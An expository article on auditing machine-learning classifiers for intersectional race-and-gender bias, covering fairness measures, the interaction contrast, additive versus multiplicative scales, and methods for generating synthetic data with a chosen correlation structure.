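# Auditing Machine-Learning Models for Intersectional Bias with Synthetic Data of Known Correlation Structure

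## What a synthetic-data audit for intersectional bias is

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. In a bias audit, an auditor compares the decisions such a model makes for different groups of people. Intersectional bias is bias tied to a combination of characteristics, such as being both Black and a woman, which an auditor could miss or underestimate by looking at race and gender separately. A synthetic-data audit looks for this bias using artificial records. Whoever generates the records chooses their correlation structure, meaning how race, gender, income and the outcome are related. The auditor can then work from a known correlation structure, which records of real people seldom provide.

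### Classifiers, subgroups and two measures of fairness

A classifier is a model that uses a rule learned from past cases to sort new ones into categories, in the simplest case two, such as "approve" and "reject". A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, gender or caste, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A sensitive attribute can affect the classifier's decisions even if it is not an input, because other features can carry information about it. These are called proxy features. For example, a postcode may reveal a good deal about race.

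A subgroup is the set of people who share the same values of two or more sensitive attributes. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give the smallest case, in which two races and two genders make four subgroups: white men, non-white men, white women and non-white women.

The simplest measure of fairness compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, write it for a subgroup S and a classifier f as

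SP(S) = P(f(x) = 1 | x in S) − P(f(x) = 1 | x not in S),

where f(x) = 1 is the favourable decision. A value of zero is statistical parity, which other authors call demographic parity. Some auditors prefer one number for the whole audit. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, takes the highest selection rate of any group minus the lowest.

The other measure compares error rates, so the auditor has to know the right answer for each person. The true-positive rate is the share accepted among those who should be accepted. The false-positive rate is the share accepted among those who should be rejected. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when both rates are the same in every group. Papers differ on what "equal opportunity" means. Kearns and his co-authors, discussed next, use it for equal false-positive rates, while *Overcoming the Resolution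 Limit* (2026) uses it for equal true-positive rates.

The two measures can conflict. Say 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. A classifier that approves exactly those 100 people makes no errors in either group, yet its selection rates are 60% and 40%. To approve 50 of each, it would have to turn down ten men who would repay and accept ten women who would not. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count this against statistical parity, since it can reward predictions that everyone knows to be wrong. Error rates can mislead too, because if the "right answers" are past decisions by biased people, a model can make no errors and be as biased as they were.

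### Fair by race, fair by gender

Both measures can come out perfect for race and perfect for gender while the model treats every combination of the two as differently as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show this with a toy classifier that accepts a person if and only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. Race and gender are independent in their imagined population, and each is split evenly, so the four subgroups are the same size. The selection rates are then:

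| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who reads only the margins of the table finds that the classifier accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so both single-attribute gaps are zero. But the cells inside the table show that it accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. These opposite effects of gender cancel out in the averages. Comparing error rates by race or gender alone doesn't reveal the bias either. Suppose a coin toss, unrelated to race or gender, determines who deserves acceptance. The false-positive rate is then 50% for men, for women and for each race, even though the classifier accepts every undeserving Black man and no undeserving Black woman.

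Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit a party. Their answer is subgroup fairness: the auditor should demand parity across a large family of subgroups, and not only across the handful that single attributes define. The family needs a limit, though. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong, if one is allowed to define that group afterwards. So they fix the family in advance, for example as all combinations of the sensitive attributes. They also weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, and ask that

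(share of the population) × (gap from the overall rate) ≤ γ

for every subgroup, where γ is a small tolerance. Even checking this is difficult when the family is large. They prove that the check is computationally equivalent to a learning problem (weak agnostic learning) that is intractable in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods may still manage it on a particular dataset.

Himmelreich and colleagues object to the weighting. They point out that a gap in rates cannot exceed 1, so with γ = 0.01 a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. This, they argue, lowers the standard for exactly the people a fairness rule should protect. The weighting is there because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a few people. Both points seem right as far as they go, and the dispute comes more from small samples than from disagreement about fairness.

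### Crenshaw's claim

The idea of intersectional bias comes from law and is older than the machine-learning literature. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how American courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. Because General Motors had hired white women in the earlier period, the court saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. The court held that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both".

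Crenshaw concluded that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Fairness researchers often read this as arithmetic. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, take it to mean that an intersectional effect must exceed the sum of the separate effects. If being Black lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 10 percentage points and being a woman lowers it by 5, additive effects would lower a Black woman's chance by 15. Only a departure from 15 is an interaction, which researchers measure with the interaction contrast, a difference between differences in the four subgroups' rates.

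This working definition is narrower than what Crenshaw described, and Rahul and colleagues say that it is not the theory's own. Crenshaw wrote that Black women sometimes meet discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, sometimes as the combined effect of both, and sometimes specifically as Black women. The combined effect may be purely additive. If a Black woman is 15 points down for two separate reasons, an audit that looks only for interactions will miss her disadvantage.

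### Why real records often cannot settle the question

Another of Crenshaw's cases shows the most familiar obstacle, small numbers. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the plaintiff's promotion statistics showed a significant gap between men and women and a smaller one between Black and white men. The courts would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case from figures on Black women alone. Promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have brought their share to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

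Subgroups shrink fast as attributes multiply. With n two-valued attributes, the number of subgroups is 2ⁿ. Himmelreich and colleagues give a modest European list of three two-valued attributes, a three-valued gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which yields 2,592 subgroups even without age. Two attributes can be enough to make small subgroups a problem. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a single wave of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans.

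The smallest subgroup an auditor can test depends on how often the model rejects people overall. Ferrara and colleagues calculated this limit at the conventional 5% significance level. If a model rejects half of everybody, it must reject at least nine people in a subgroup of ten before the difference counts as more than chance. If it rejects 90% of everybody, a subgroup needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if the model rejects every member. They call this a resolution limit, below which the auditor cannot tell a fair model from a badly unfair one. Collecting more data would help, but there may be few more people to sample, and measuring error rates also requires establishing the right answer for each person, which is expensive.

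Sensitive attributes are often missing from the data. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's manual for examiners, lists the exceptions, which include self-tests and the monitoring that fair-lending law requires. Elsewhere, people decline to answer or records contradict each other, and Tomar writes that most institutions that run audits do so without complete demographic data. Outside auditors have even less data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes agencies that see only a bank's loan decisions, because privacy rules often stop the bank from releasing its data.

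European law now pushes auditors towards synthetic data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets organisations process especially sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The first condition in the new Article 4a, whose text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is that organisations cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".

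Even when an auditor has data on plenty of people and knows everyone's race and gender, those attributes are still correlated with others, such as income. Suppose a model uses only income, and approves 80% of applicants who are not poor and 40% of those who are. If half of the Black women who apply are poor, compared with a quarter of the applicants in each other subgroup, the model will approve 60% of Black women and 70% of everyone else. An auditor who sees only race, gender and the decisions would find a shortfall specific to Black women, although the model has no rule about race, gender or the two combined. The shortfall may well be unfair, but it is a different fault from a rule that penalises the combination, and it needs a different repair. Rahul and colleagues give this correlation between attributes as a reason for using synthetic test subjects. An auditor who knows the applicants'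 incomes can compare people within each income level, but each split leaves fewer people in the subgroup, so the sample may again be too small.

The last obstacle is that an auditor who applies a measure to real data and finds no interaction cannot tell whether there is none or the measure is unable to detect one, because real records do not list the biases that shaped them. Kanubala and Valera generate their own data for this reason.

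### Generated data and the three uses

Synthetic records remove each of these obstacles. A researcher can generate ten thousand records for every subgroup, assign each a known race and gender, and draw the attributes independently or with any correlation the question requires. Some researchers use structural equations, formulas that produce each variable from its causes plus random noise. Others write descriptions of invented people or use a learned generator, a model fitted to real records that then produces artificial ones.

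The drawback of simulated data is that everything in it rests on somebody's assumptions. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) notes that simulations rely on assumptions about the truth even more heavily than other ways of filling gaps in collected data. A wrong assumption ruins the result if the records are meant to represent the population of a real town. But when a researcher is testing whether a measure can find an interaction of a certain size, the assumption cannot be wrong, because it defines the correct answer.

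Researchers use generated data in three ways. One is to train a model on planted bias, a disparity of known form and size that the researcher builds into the data. *FairSelect* (2026) does this for clinical prediction. It starts with a baseline dataset in which subgroups vary but no single bias dominates, then adds datasets that each isolate one kind of bias and pairs each with the technique meant to correct it. When the outcome depends on group membership, for example, it tests reweighting the training examples. Such an experiment can show how a known form of bias affects a learning method, with or without a correction.

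Synthetic data can also be used to test the audit measure itself. Kanubala and Valera simulate loan decisions in five versions: no bias, bias on one attribute, separate biases on two attributes, an interaction only, and separate biases with an interaction. They then compute existing fairness measures on each version. Such a test does not require a trained model, because the generated decisions can be audited directly. For data of the kind generated, it can show how a measure responds to a known bias and whether it indicates bias when there is none.

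The remaining use is probing, which means sending constructed inputs to a finished model and comparing its outputs. Rahul and colleagues created profiles of ten thousand fictional Indian people with six sensitive attributes, among them caste, religion and sexual orientation, and had language models answer a questionnaire about each. They drew the attributes independently, except that caste appears only with religions in which it occurs. Probing can show how a particular model responds to combinations of attributes in its inputs. The researcher knows the inputs but doesn't know in advance what bias the model has, if any, and whether the probe finds it depends on the measure. Rahul and colleagues therefore tested their measure on data from which they had removed every interaction, and on data to which they had added interactions of chosen sizes, to check how far its results on real models can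 be trusted.

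## How an interaction between attributes is defined and measured

To measure an interaction between race and gender, an auditor needs the selection rates of all four subgroups. Write rate(r, g) for the rate among people of race r and gender g, where r is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, and g is 1 for women and 0 for men. White men, (0,0), are the reference group. Being Black changes the rate by rate(1,0) − rate(0,0), being a woman changes it by rate(0,1) − rate(0,0), and being both changes it by rate(1,1) − rate(0,0). VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for epidemiologists, subtract the two separate effects from the joint one, which leaves

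interaction contrast = rate(1,1) − rate(1,0) − rate(0,1) + rate(0,0).

Regrouping the same four terms gives the race gap among women minus the race gap among men, so the contrast is zero exactly when the two gaps are equal.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this quantity the standard interaction contrast, while researchers on health inequality often call it the "excess intersectional disparity". *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of mental-health studies, defines the excess intersectional disparity as the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and doubly privileged groups, minus the sum of the gaps for the two groups with only one disadvantage.

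### Three tables of approval rates

Each row below gives the approval rates of an invented lender with equal numbers of applicants in the four subgroups.

| | White men (0,0) | Black men (1,0) | White women (0,1) | Black women (1,1) | Race gap | Gender gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Table B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
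| Table C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In Table A, being Black or being a woman lowers an applicant's approval rate by 10 percentage points, and being both lowers it by 20. The effects are additive, and the contrast is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0. In Table B, Black men and white women are approved as often as white men, but the rate for Black women is 20 points lower. The single-attribute gaps and the approval rate for Black women are the same in A and B, so an auditor can distinguish the two lenders only by looking at Black men and white women. Table C has no single-attribute gaps, like the toy classifier that accepts only Black men and white women and has a contrast of −2, the largest size possible. The highest rate minus the lowest, which some auditors report as their only number, is 0.2 in all three tables.

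The contrast doesn't show which group is worse off. If a lender approves 40% of white men and 60% of everyone else, the contrast is −0.2, just as in Table B. Its sign also flips if the auditor counts rejections instead of approvals, or swaps the codes for men and women. So an auditor should always report the four rates alongside the contrast.

The size of an interaction also depends on the reference point. Rahul and colleagues measure from the average of the whole population rather than from one reference group. For Black women in Table B, this gives 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.55 = −0.05, a quarter of the contrast. The contrast is always four times as large when the two attributes are independent and evenly split, so readers comparing papers need to check which reference point each one uses.

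### Four types of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera combine the contrast with the two single-attribute gaps to define four types of discrimination.

| Type | Single-attribute gaps | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One is non-zero | Zero |
| Multiple | Both are non-zero | Zero |
| Intersectional | Both are zero | Non-zero |
| Compounded | Both are non-zero | Non-zero |

If there is an interaction and only one of the gaps is non-zero, they count the case as compounded.

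By these definitions, Table A shows multiple discrimination, Table B compounded discrimination and Table C intersectional discrimination. The label for B is odd, because most people would probably picture intersectional discrimination as a lender rejecting Black women more often and treating everyone else alike. That case doesn't meet the definition because the extra rejections of Black women lower the averages for both Black people and women.

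A lender that harms only Black women cannot meet the definition. If the subgroups are equal in size, both gaps are zero only when Black women have the same approval rate as white men, and Black men the same rate as white women. If the sizes differ, these rates need not match exactly, but as long as race and gender are independent, an advantage of Black men over white men must offset any disadvantage of Black women compared with white women.

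Kanubala and Valera's illustration has the same difficulty. They cite a study of job applications in which women with Turkish names got fewer interview invitations than women with German-sounding names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. The name alone made a difference, so one of the gaps is probably not zero. Their account also does not mention the fourth group needed to compute the contrast, women with German-sounding names who wear a headscarf.

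Epidemiologists use different terms for these patterns. VanderWeele and Knol call an interaction "pure" when a factor has an effect in one group but not in another, as in Table B, where race matters only among women. They call it a "crossover" interaction when the effect changes direction, as in Table C, where being Black hurts men and helps women. A bias that the fairness literature calls "purely intersectional" may therefore be a crossover interaction in epidemiology.

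### Planting an interaction with a product term

A researcher who wants to build an interaction into data usually writes a formula with a product term, meaning the two attributes multiplied together:

rate = a + b × race + c × gender + d × (race × gender).

When a researcher sets b and c to zero so that only the interaction remains, the result depends on how the attributes are coded. If the codes are 0 and 1, the product is 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else. With a = 0.6 and d = −0.2, the formula gives Table B. If the codes are −1 and 1, the product is 1 for white men and Black women, and −1 for the other two subgroups. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the formula gives Table C.

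VanderWeele and Knol show that, with 0/1 coding, d equals the interaction contrast and b is the effect of race in the reference group only, which here is men. The average race gap across subgroups of equal size is b + d/2, so setting b to zero still leaves a gap of d/2. With −1/1 coding, b is half the average gap and the interaction contrast is 4d. Either coding can produce either table. For example, 0/1 coding produces Table C with a = 0.6, b = c = −0.2 and d = 0.4.

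The choice matters for anyone who labels a dataset by its formula. Kanubala and Valera use 0/1 coding, and in the dataset they call intersectional, they give only the product term a non-zero weight. By their own definition, the bias they add to that dataset is therefore compounded.

### Association and cause

A model can have a non-zero contrast without responding to race or gender at all. The income-only lender in the previous section has a contrast of −0.1, but changing the race or gender on an application would not change its decision.

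VanderWeele and Knol distinguish effect heterogeneity from causal interaction. Effect heterogeneity means that the effect of one factor differs between groups, whatever the reason. Causal interaction means that changing both factors would produce the joint effect. In their example, a drug works better for people with one hair colour because hair colour is associated with a gene. Dyeing a patient's hair would not make the drug work better, so the example shows effect heterogeneity but not causal interaction. To claim a causal interaction, a researcher has to rule out hidden explanations, such as the gene, for both factors.

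### Interaction depends on the scale

So far, "no interaction" has meant that differences in rates add up. One could equally ask whether ratios multiply. The ratio measure is

rate(1,1) × rate(0,0) ÷ [rate(1,0) × rate(0,1)],

and a value of 1 means no interaction. The two measures can point in opposite directions. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. The contrast is almost +3 percentage points, so the joint effect is far greater than the sum. The ratio measure is 0.78, so it is smaller than the product.

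If both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, additive or multiplicative. Table A, for example, has a contrast of zero, but its ratio measure is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting that an interaction exists on some scale is uninteresting, because this only means that both factors affect the outcome.

Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, adds effects on a third scale, the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the rate. Suppose white men have a rate of 0.5, a log-odds of 0, and that being Black and being a woman each lower the log-odds by 1. The rates are then 0.5 for white men, 0.269 for both Black men and white women, and 0.119 for Black women. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, but the contrast in rates is 0.081. The first drop of 1 in log-odds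 lowers the rate by 23 percentage points and the second by only 15, because the rate has less room to fall as it approaches zero.

### Cut-offs turn additive penalties into interactions

Many models compute a score and approve everyone above a cut-off. Say a model uses additive penalties, starting from a score of 0 for white men and subtracting 1 for being Black and 1 for being a woman. Black men and white women then score −1, and Black women score −2. With a cut-off of −1.5, the model rejects only Black women, so the approval rates are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the contrast is −1. With the same penalties and a cut-off of −0.5, it approves only white men, and the contrast is +1.

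In practice, people in the same subgroup have different scores, which softens the jump but doesn't remove it. The log-odds example is in effect a cut-off applied to additive scores with random variation around them. Keep the same two penalties and vary only how strict the lender is:

| Lender | White men | Black men and white women, each | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.5 | −0.081 |
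| Middling | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.081 |

All three lenders score applicants by the same rule, but an auditor who looked only at approvals could report an extra penalty for Black women at the first, additive effects at the second, and a combined penalty smaller than the sum of the separate ones at the third. Kanubala and Valera also generate loan decisions with a cut-off, so even their dataset with two additive penalties may have a non-zero contrast in approval rates. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding answers to whole numbers has a similar effect.

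Such an interaction is real. When the cut-off is −1.5, only Black women are denied loans. But the model has no specific rule about Black women, and removing either of the two penalties would get them approved. An auditor who can see the scores should therefore test both the scores and the decisions.

### Which scale to use

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to measure interaction on an additive or a multiplicative scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that researchers commonly test for departures from multiplicative effects, perhaps out of habit from study designs that yield only odds ratios, but that recent work favours the additive scale.

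The main argument for the additive scale is that it shows how many people are affected. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, which matters to a doctor who has only 100 doses. The contrast is the difference between these two effects, 3 percentage points.

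The additive scale can also reveal something about individuals. The rejection rates in Table B are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a contrast of 0.2. Suppose that nothing else explains the differences between subgroups, and that being Black or being a woman never helps anyone get a loan. Results set out by VanderWeele and Knol then imply that the lender would reject at least 20% of applicants if they were Black women but approve the same people if they were Black men or white women. Without the second assumption, the data would not support this conclusion, because the rejection rate for Black women (0.6) would have to exceed the sum of the rates for Black men and white women (0.8).

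Scales other than the additive one are used partly for convenience, since standard software for logistic regression automatically reports interactions on the log-odds scale. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that this largely explains why studies rarely report additive interaction. In a sample of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed interaction, but only one reported it on the additive scale. Some evidence also suggests that ratios are more stable than differences. In one set of 125 meta-analyses, effects varied detectably between studies in 47% when measured as differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this may only reflect how easily variation can be detected on each scale.

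A better reason to use the ratio measure is that some processes multiply probabilities. Suppose a firm's CV screen passes 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, regardless of gender. Its interviewers then hire 50% of the men and 40% of the women they see, regardless of race. The overall hiring rates are 0.40 for white men, 0.30 for Black men, 0.32 for white women and 0.24 for Black women. The contrast is 0.02, but the ratio measure is exactly 1, meaning no interaction. The ratio measure describes this process better because the two biases are unconnected and act at separate stages. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a disease that develops in two independent stages.

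They recommend reporting both scales. *When social identities intersect*, a study of growth among Muslim and Hindu children in India, does so for religion and caste. For bias audits, the additive scale seems the better default, since auditors already report gaps as differences in rates and want to know how many people are affected. The log-odds scale is more useful for examining what a logistic model has learned.

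### How precisely an auditor can measure the contrast

An auditor estimates the four rates from a limited number of people, so some of the contrast may be chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that chance error. For four separate groups of people it is

√( sum over the four subgroups of p(1 − p)/n ),

where p is a subgroup's rate and n the number of people in it. With 10,000 people in four equal subgroups and rates near one half, each subgroup contributes 0.25/2,500 = 0.0001, and the standard error is √0.0004 = 0.02. The standard error of the race gap in the same data is 0.01. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the auditor needs four times as many people to measure the contrast as precisely as the gap.

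The smallest subgroup largely determines the standard error. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 people are Black women, and the rest are split equally among the other three subgroups. Those 50 contribute 0.25/50 = 0.005 to the variance, and the standard error rises to about 0.07. Even unlimited data on the other three subgroups would barely lower it. At the conventional 5% significance level, such an audit would detect the contrast in Table B about 80% of the time and a contrast half that size about 30% of the time.

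### Intersectionality as a theory of social structure

Some researchers object to equating intersectionality with a statistical interaction on any scale. The theory concerns racism, sexism and the institutions that sustain them, whereas a product term multiplies two facts about a person. Agénor (2020), in *Future Directions for Incorporating Intersectionality Into Quantitative Population Health Research*, observes that most quantitative studies in the field examine social identities rather than social inequalities. *Understanding unequal ageing* calls it an error to treat the absence of an interaction as evidence against intersectionality, because it regards intersectionality as a framework for understanding social power and group differences, not a hypothesis that data could refute. Kanubala and Valera, who do use the interaction contrast, also write that overlapping systems of oppression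 produce distinct experiences of discrimination. They hope that causal methods will come closer to capturing this by separating direct effects, indirect effects and interactions.

The link between intersectionality theory and non-additive effects comes from outside computer science. *Incorporating intersectionality theory into population health research methodology* (2014) describes the theory as developed to address the non-additivity of the effects of gender and race. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* reports that two intersectionality researchers, Bowleg and Bauer, argued against assuming additive effects. Their evidence was a study of referrals for a heart procedure that used fictional patients who differed in age, gender and race.

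Rahul and colleagues reply that the contrast is a working definition and measures interaction, not harm. The objection seems right about what the word "intersectionality" means, but the contrast is still useful because it affects which repair will work. If the lender in Table A raises approvals by 10 percentage points for Black applicants and by 10 for women, all four subgroups reach a rate of 0.6. If the lender in Table B does the same, both single-attribute gaps close, but the rates become 0.6 for white men, 0.7 for Black men, 0.7 for white women and 0.6 for Black women. The contrast is still −0.2, and Black women are still 10 points behind Black men and white women, the other two groups the lender meant to help.

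The group with the largest interaction contrast is not necessarily the worst off. *The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* uses census records of 10.7 million people to examine who lacks social security. Among indigenous women with a disability, 19.8% had none, 1.6 percentage points more than the 18.2% predicted by adding up the separate effects. Among indigenous men with a disability, 22.1% had none, but this was only 0.6 points above the additive prediction. An auditor who ranked the two groups by interaction would put the women first, although a larger share of the men lacked social security.

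## Generating data with a chosen correlation structure

The tables in the last section give approval rates for four subgroups of equal size. To build a dataset, a researcher also has to decide how common each attribute is, how race relates to gender, and how both relate to features such as income. Researchers usually record these relationships in a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of variables. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line.

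### The standard recipe

The standard recipe starts from normal variables, which follow the bell curve, because it is easy to give them any valid set of correlations. Cario and Nelson (1997), in *Modeling and Generating Random Vectors with Arbitrary Marginal Distributions and Correlation Matrix*, call it NORTA, for "normal to anything". Other authors call it the Gaussian copula method. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables depend on each other, apart from how each one behaves alone. The recipe has four steps:

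1. Choose a marginal distribution for each variable, meaning its distribution when one ignores all the others.
2. Choose a correlation matrix for the underlying normal variables, which statisticians call latent because they do not appear in the finished data.
3. Draw independent normal numbers e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and mix them using the Cholesky factor. This is a triangular matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by its own transpose.
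4. Convert each mixed number to its percentile, and look up the value at that percentile in the marginal distribution from step 1.

Suppose half the applicants are Black, half are women, and incomes are log-normal, with a median of $40,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. The latent correlation is 0.5 between race and gender, and −0.4 between each of them and income. The Cholesky factor then gives

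Z₁ = e₁

Z₂ = 0.5e₁ + 0.866e₂

Z₃ = −0.4e₁ − 0.231e₂ + 0.887e₃.

In the second line, the 0.5 makes Z₂ correlate with Z₁, and the 0.866 keeps the variance of Z₂ at 1, since 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. If the three draws are 0.8, −1.0 and 0.5, then Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are 0.8, −0.466 and 0.354. For a binary variable, step 4 splits the values at a threshold, which is 0 when each group contains half the people. A positive Z₁ means Black and a positive Z₂ means a woman, so this applicant is a Black man. His Z₃ is at the 64th percentile, which corresponds to an income of about $47,750. Repeating this process 10,000 times produces the dataset.

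Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, used a Cholesky factor in this way to test a method that forces a neural network to meet a fairness rule. They generated 32 datasets, each with 40,000 records and 150 features. They split the features into blocks of about 20, gave each block a base correlation of 0.3, and then shifted 50 features to make them correlate with a binary sensitive attribute. Because the data have only one sensitive attribute, they cannot contain an interaction between sensitive attributes. Adding a second one to the correlation matrix would not be enough to create an interaction, for reasons explained below.

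### Cutting normal variables shrinks their correlation

The correlations a researcher chooses in step 2 are not the ones in the finished data. Two normal variables with correlation r fall on the same side of their medians with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 2/3 when r is 0.5. For two balanced binary variables, the correlation is the share of people on whom they match minus the share on whom they differ, here 2/3 − 1/3. So the latent 0.5 between race and gender becomes 0.33. Marchetti and Wermuth (2015), in *Palindromic Bernoulli distributions*, give the general formula,

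binary correlation = (2/π) × arcsin(r),

and its inverse, r = sin(π/2 × target). To end up with 0.5, the researcher has to start from 0.71.

Cutting only one variable of a pair also weakens the correlation. *High-dimensional regression with outcomes of mixed-type using the multivariate spike-and-slab LASSO* (2025) includes a proof that if one of two normal variables is cut at its median, their correlation cannot exceed √(2/π), about 0.80, even if the two were identical before the cut. In the example above, the skewed income distribution weakens the correlation a little more, and the latent −0.4 between race and income becomes −0.30.

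When the cuts are not at the median, no such simple formula exists, but a computer can search for the latent correlation that produces the requested correlation between the binary variables. Without this correction, the error can be large. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, requested a correlation of 0.8 between two binary variables with means of 0.7 and 0.6. Without the correction, the correlation averaged 0.57 over 1,000 samples of 10,000 records each.

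The correction works for any single pair that the recipe can reproduce, but with three or more variables the corrected values may not form a valid correlation matrix. For example, if Z₁ and Z₂ are both almost identical to Z₃, they cannot be nearly unrelated to each other. *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs* (Shukla, Hasenbein and Kutanoglu, 2026) replaces an invalid latent matrix with the closest valid one. This keeps every marginal distribution correct but makes the correlations approximate, and the problem gets worse with more variables.

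### Limits on correlations between binary variables

Some correlations are impossible for binary variables, whatever the method. Suppose 10% of people have a disability and 50% are women. The correlation is highest if every disabled person is a woman, but even then 40% of the population are women without a disability. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, the two standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, and the correlation is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. For attributes held by shares p and q of the population, the maximum is

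(min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Two binary attributes can be generated without normal variables if their correlation is within the limits. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) gives a method that draws the first attribute, then draws the second with a probability that depends on the first. To get a correlation of 0.2 in this example, the researcher would make women 80% of disabled people and 46.7% of everyone else.

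A set of correlations for three attributes can be impossible even when each pair is within its limits. *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) gives an example with correlations of −0.95 between the first and second variables, 0.5 between the first and third, and −0.4 between the second and third. These correlations are possible for normal variables but not for balanced binary ones. With binary variables, the first and second would have to match in 2.5% of people, the first and third in 75%, and the second and third in 30%. The 75% and 30% add up to 105%, but the most they could add up to is 102.5%, because the third variable matches exactly one of the first two in the 97.5% of people where those differ, and at most both in the other 2.5%.

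The correlation of 0.8 that Wong and Ben Chaouch requested was part of a three-variable example with the same fault. After correcting each latent correlation, they still got only 0.62, which they attributed to an impossible latent matrix. But no method could have succeeded, because their numbers imply both that 0.04% of people have the third attribute without the second and that at least 4% have the first and third without the second.

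### Why a correlation matrix cannot specify an interaction

Suppose race, gender and the lender's decision are all binary. They have eight possible combinations, or cells, whose probabilities must sum to 1, so the distribution has seven free parameters. Setting the three means and three pairwise correlations leaves one parameter free, and the interaction between race and gender in the lender's decision depends on it.

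Table A from the last section has additive effects, and Table B has a contrast of −0.2. If the lender in Table B lowers all its approval rates by 5 percentage points, the two overall approval rates are the same as well:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Overall | Race gap | Gender gap | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
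| Table B, lowered | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

When the subgroups are equal in size, both lenders have the same three means and the same three correlations. If a researcher specifies only those six numbers, the data could match either lender, and the contrast could be anything from −1.6 to 1.6.

The software must still set the seventh number. In an example from Wong and Ben Chaouch, the means are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the correlations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and their program returns one of the many sets of cell probabilities that fit. If the third variable is the decision, that set has an interaction contrast of −0.62, and the others range from about −1.14 to −0.06. The program is meant only to produce the right correlations, and any of these sets does that. But a fairness researcher who used the returned set would unintentionally build a large interaction into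 the data.

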